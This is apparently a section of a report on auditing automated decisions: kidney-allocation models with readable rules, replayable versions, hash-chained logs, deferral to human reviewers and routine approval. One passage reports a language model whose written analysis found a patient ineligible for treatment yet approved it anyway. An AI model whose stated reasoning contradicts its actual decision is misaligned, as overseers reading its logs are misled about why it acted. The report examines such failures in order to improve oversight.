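Pollack and colleagues emphasise the kidneys that the system might save. Of 2,738 discarded test kidneys with a KDPI below 85 per cent, it flagged 1,920 for out-of-sequence offers. They project that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023. However, the system doesn't find a centre that will accept a flagged kidney. Its error rates also imply that it would have sent about 37 per cent of all test kidneys out of sequence, including about 2,400 that one of the first 100 patients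 had accepted.

### A formula readable as written

An auditor can review the 113 rules behind the two models' recommendations instead of more than 20,000 decisions. As a trial, Pollack and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6. The agent selected 18 research papers and two other documents, then compared the rules with them. It kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and proposed changing eight from out of sequence to in order. Six of those eight concern high creatinine, which can be a sign of temporary kidney injury.

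This audit is weak evidence that the eight rules are wrong. The researchers told the agent to prioritize the creatinine question and let it devise its own criteria, and no clinicians have validated its conclusions. The papers it cited on creatinine report how well such kidneys work after transplant, while the rules predict whether surgeons will accept them. If surgeons keep refusing these kidneys, offering them in order will waste more of them, even if they would have worked well.

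By reading the rules, a clinician can also spot accidental patterns without running the model. Pollack and colleagues admit that some rules may reflect correlations and not causes. Their example is a donor height below 65 centimetres, which stands in for an age below two, a condition that would make medical sense. If a coordinator entered an adult's height as 64, in inches, the height rule would treat the donor as an infant, but a rule about age would not. Another rule applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never match a new donor.

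The readable model was 1.3 percentage points less accurate here than XGBoost (80.2 per cent against 81.5). The loss is small, but Rudin's case for interpretable models gives reason to hope for a smaller one.

### Frozen versions and recorded sources

An auditor who has the exact version of a model and the inputs it received can rerun a decision and check whether the result is the same. This would show, for instance, whether a software fault had dropped a patient from a list. The system must also record any random numbers it uses, such as the one used to choose between the two British liver lists. Exact replay is harder with a language model because its answers can vary between runs.

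Storing old versions of a model is fairly inexpensive, but a model that is never updated goes out of date. The share of kidneys accepted early fell from 72 per cent in 2016–2019 to 58 per cent in 2023–2025, so a model frozen in 2019 would have kept too many kidneys in the standard order of offers. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes numbered, reversible updates. The operator could restore the previous version if a new one failed, though somebody would have to test every update.

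Replay also repeats any mistake in the inputs, so each input needs a recorded source. The national registry shows when a centre accepted a kidney, but not whether it was the left or the right one. For 23 per cent of donors, Pollack and colleagues had to infer which kidney an early acceptance referred to. Recording such details takes staff time, but without them an auditor using replay can confirm only that the software calculated correctly. In a warning centre, the recorded source would show whether data came from a test or a live sensor.

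### An agent with explicit beliefs and rules

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies similar ideas to robots at civil nuclear sites. Software turns sensor readings into explicit statements, called beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B". The robot's main program, called an agent, uses these beliefs to choose among plans that people wrote in advance. Neural networks may help interpret images but do not choose the plan.

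In their example, a wheeled robot measuring radiation in a store of waste drums sets off for point B but goes to point C instead. An operator who asks why can read what led to the change, which was a stored belief about an obstacle and a rule against collisions. The belief may still be false, perhaps because a neural network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, so the researchers suggest showing the operator the image as well.

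An inspector could also test the robot before it enters the store. She could ask why it can't go to a certain point, and the software would try out the instruction without moving the robot. It might report that the point is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Model checking examines every decision the agent's program could make and can prove, for instance, that it will never choose a forbidden point. The proof covers how the agent chooses a plan, but not whether the beliefs behind that choice are true.

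Simulated cases can do the same for an allocation model. Scoring the same patient with and without cancer exposed the fault in the British liver score, and running the same adult donor with a height of 64 and of 163 would expose the height rule. Someone has to invent the cases, and the auditor learns nothing about cases nobody thought of.

Tools for checking such agents exist, but Luckcuck and colleagues only describe a design and leave building it to future work. Their proposal therefore has no test results, whereas the kidney system has at least been tested on past records.

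### Reasons written in advance and logs that show tampering

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a system in which language models handle decisions such as insurance appeals. It splits each decision into steps, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging the conclusion. When the system chooses its own path through these steps, it logs each choice and the reason for it before carrying out the step. An auditor can then be sure that nobody made up the reason after seeing the result. Seck's demonstration cases took between five and eleven minutes, which would be acceptable for an appeal but not for a missile warning.

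The log also makes tampering visible. Each entry receives a fingerprint, calculated from its own content $c_i$ and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

The sign $\|$ joins the two texts. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, which changes completely if a single character of the text changes. If someone alters the fifth entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate the sixth fingerprint.

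Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest one. A military command could give that copy to GAO without disclosing any entry, because a fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the text. The fingerprints take up little extra storage. But an auditor can't use them to detect an event that nobody logged.

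Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against an insurer's refusal to approve treatment. The paper claims that it decided ten correctly, against six and five for two simpler ways of prompting a language model, but its own case-by-case results show nine, five and four. Seck gives more weight to the fact that both wrong decisions went to a person for approval. However, the system stopped seven of the 11 cases for a person. If it had picked those seven at random, the chance that they would include both errors would be

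$$\frac{7}{11} \times \frac{6}{10} \approx 38\%$$

The simpler methods could not refer a case to anyone, so none of their errors could be flagged. The test shows that the system runs, but gives little evidence that it can identify which of its decisions are doubtful.

### Deferral and a second assessment

If a model defers uncertain cases to a person, an auditor can check whether those cases reached someone and what that person decided. Deferral takes staff time, and it helps only if the person has time and information that the model lacked. A warning officer who saw only the model's output would have neither.

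A second assessment can supply the missing information if it uses independent data, such as readings from another type of sensor. The two kidney models agreed 98 per cent of the time when both made a recommendation, but they were not independent because they had learned from the same records. If surgeons had been refusing some kidneys for a bad reason, both models would have learned to predict those refusals.

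The donor's other kidney provides better evidence. In the 4,313 pairs that Yu and colleagues studied, the organisation treated one kidney as needing an out-of-sequence offer although the other had been accepted in sequence, at a median position of ninth on the list. The two kidneys can differ in anatomy or damage, but such an early acceptance is a good reason to question the claim that the other kidney was hard to place. Other second assessments are often slower or more expensive, and the kidney deteriorates with every hour they take.

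### A sample record for one kidney offer

The donor, times and staff in this record are invented. The two rules, C35 and C36, are the first two in the earlier table of tree rules.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Offer the left kidney of donor 0417 in order or out of sequence? |
| Inputs and sources | KDPI 52% (network software, 01:15); creatinine 1.9 (hospital laboratory, sample from 22:40); little scarring (biopsy report, 01:05); no coronary angiogram (donor's chart) |
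| Software | Model version 3.2, copy in storage |
| Rule | C36: early acceptance 37.7–64.5%, threshold 66.7%; no match in the set of 80 rules |
| Recommendation, 01:20 | Out of sequence |
| What would change it | Creatinine of 1.675 or less (rule C35) |
| Status of the rule | Under medical review, because high creatinine can be temporary; a person must decide |
| Second assessment, 01:50 | New sample, different laboratory: creatinine 1.6 |
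| Decision and reason, 01:55 | Coordinator 12: "Keep to the list. Creatinine is falling and the biopsy is good." |
| Offer, 02:00 | Patient ranked first; nobody skipped |
| Reply, 02:40 | Refused: patient has an infection |
| Latest fingerprint | 7c1e…; HRSA received a copy at 03:00 |

An auditor could run version 3.2 on these inputs, ask both laboratories to confirm their results, and see that the coordinator gave a reason before making the offer. She would also notice that a difference of 0.3 in one blood test reversed the recommendation. For an out-of-sequence offer, the record would have to list the patients the coordinator skipped. Each of those patients could see their own line without seeing anyone else's medical details.

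### A complete log with a false reason

The record can't show whether falling creatinine was the coordinator's real reason. The transplant network has already had this problem with its own logs, which contain a code for each patient who did not get an offer or refused one. In a letter to the network, HRSA (2025) reported that the code "Other, specify" appeared in about 10 per cent of ranked lists at the beginning of 2021 and in more than 30 per cent a year later. Researchers had to search the accompanying notes for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive" to find out-of-sequence offers. HRSA plans to require staff to document a justification whenever they use the code, but the longer records won't necessarily contain truer reasons.

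Language models can produce a sound rationale and then make a decision that contradicts it. In one of Seck's appeals, a simpler method wrote a long analysis that correctly found that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, then approved the treatment anyway. An auditor who read only a log of the analysis would have expected a denial.

An auditor can rerun a readable rule to establish whether the recorded rule produced the output. The auditor can't do this with a person or a language model, but can compare their stated reasons with what happened over many cases. Suppose a coordinator gives "hard to place" as the reason 200 times, and in most of those cases the donor's other kidney went to one of the first ten patients. The auditor couldn't prove any single entry false, but would have good grounds to doubt the entries as a whole.

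### Approval that becomes routine

Out-of-sequence offers also show how an exception that needs human judgement can become a habit. Procurement organisations once reserved these offers for exceptional circumstances. Yu and colleagues counted 328 kidney transplants from them in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024. In that time, the median position on the list at which organisations began skipping patients moved from 466th to 29th. People made these choices, under pressure from regulators who judged their organisations partly by how many kidneys reached a patient. Staff who approve a model's recommendations could develop the same habit, perhaps faster, because agreeing takes less effort than working out an answer.

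Checking only a sample of decisions would save effort but miss most errors. Seck's system lets its more confident decisions take effect and sends a tenth of them for review, so reviewers would miss about 90 of every 100 errors in those decisions.

An auditor can test whether reviewers check the model's recommendations by giving them past cases with planted wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. This is a better test than counting how often reviewers disagree with the model, because they should rarely disagree with a good one. The tests must be exercises, because planting errors in live cases could delay a real kidney transplant. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, their signatures in the log are no evidence that anyone checked the decisions.
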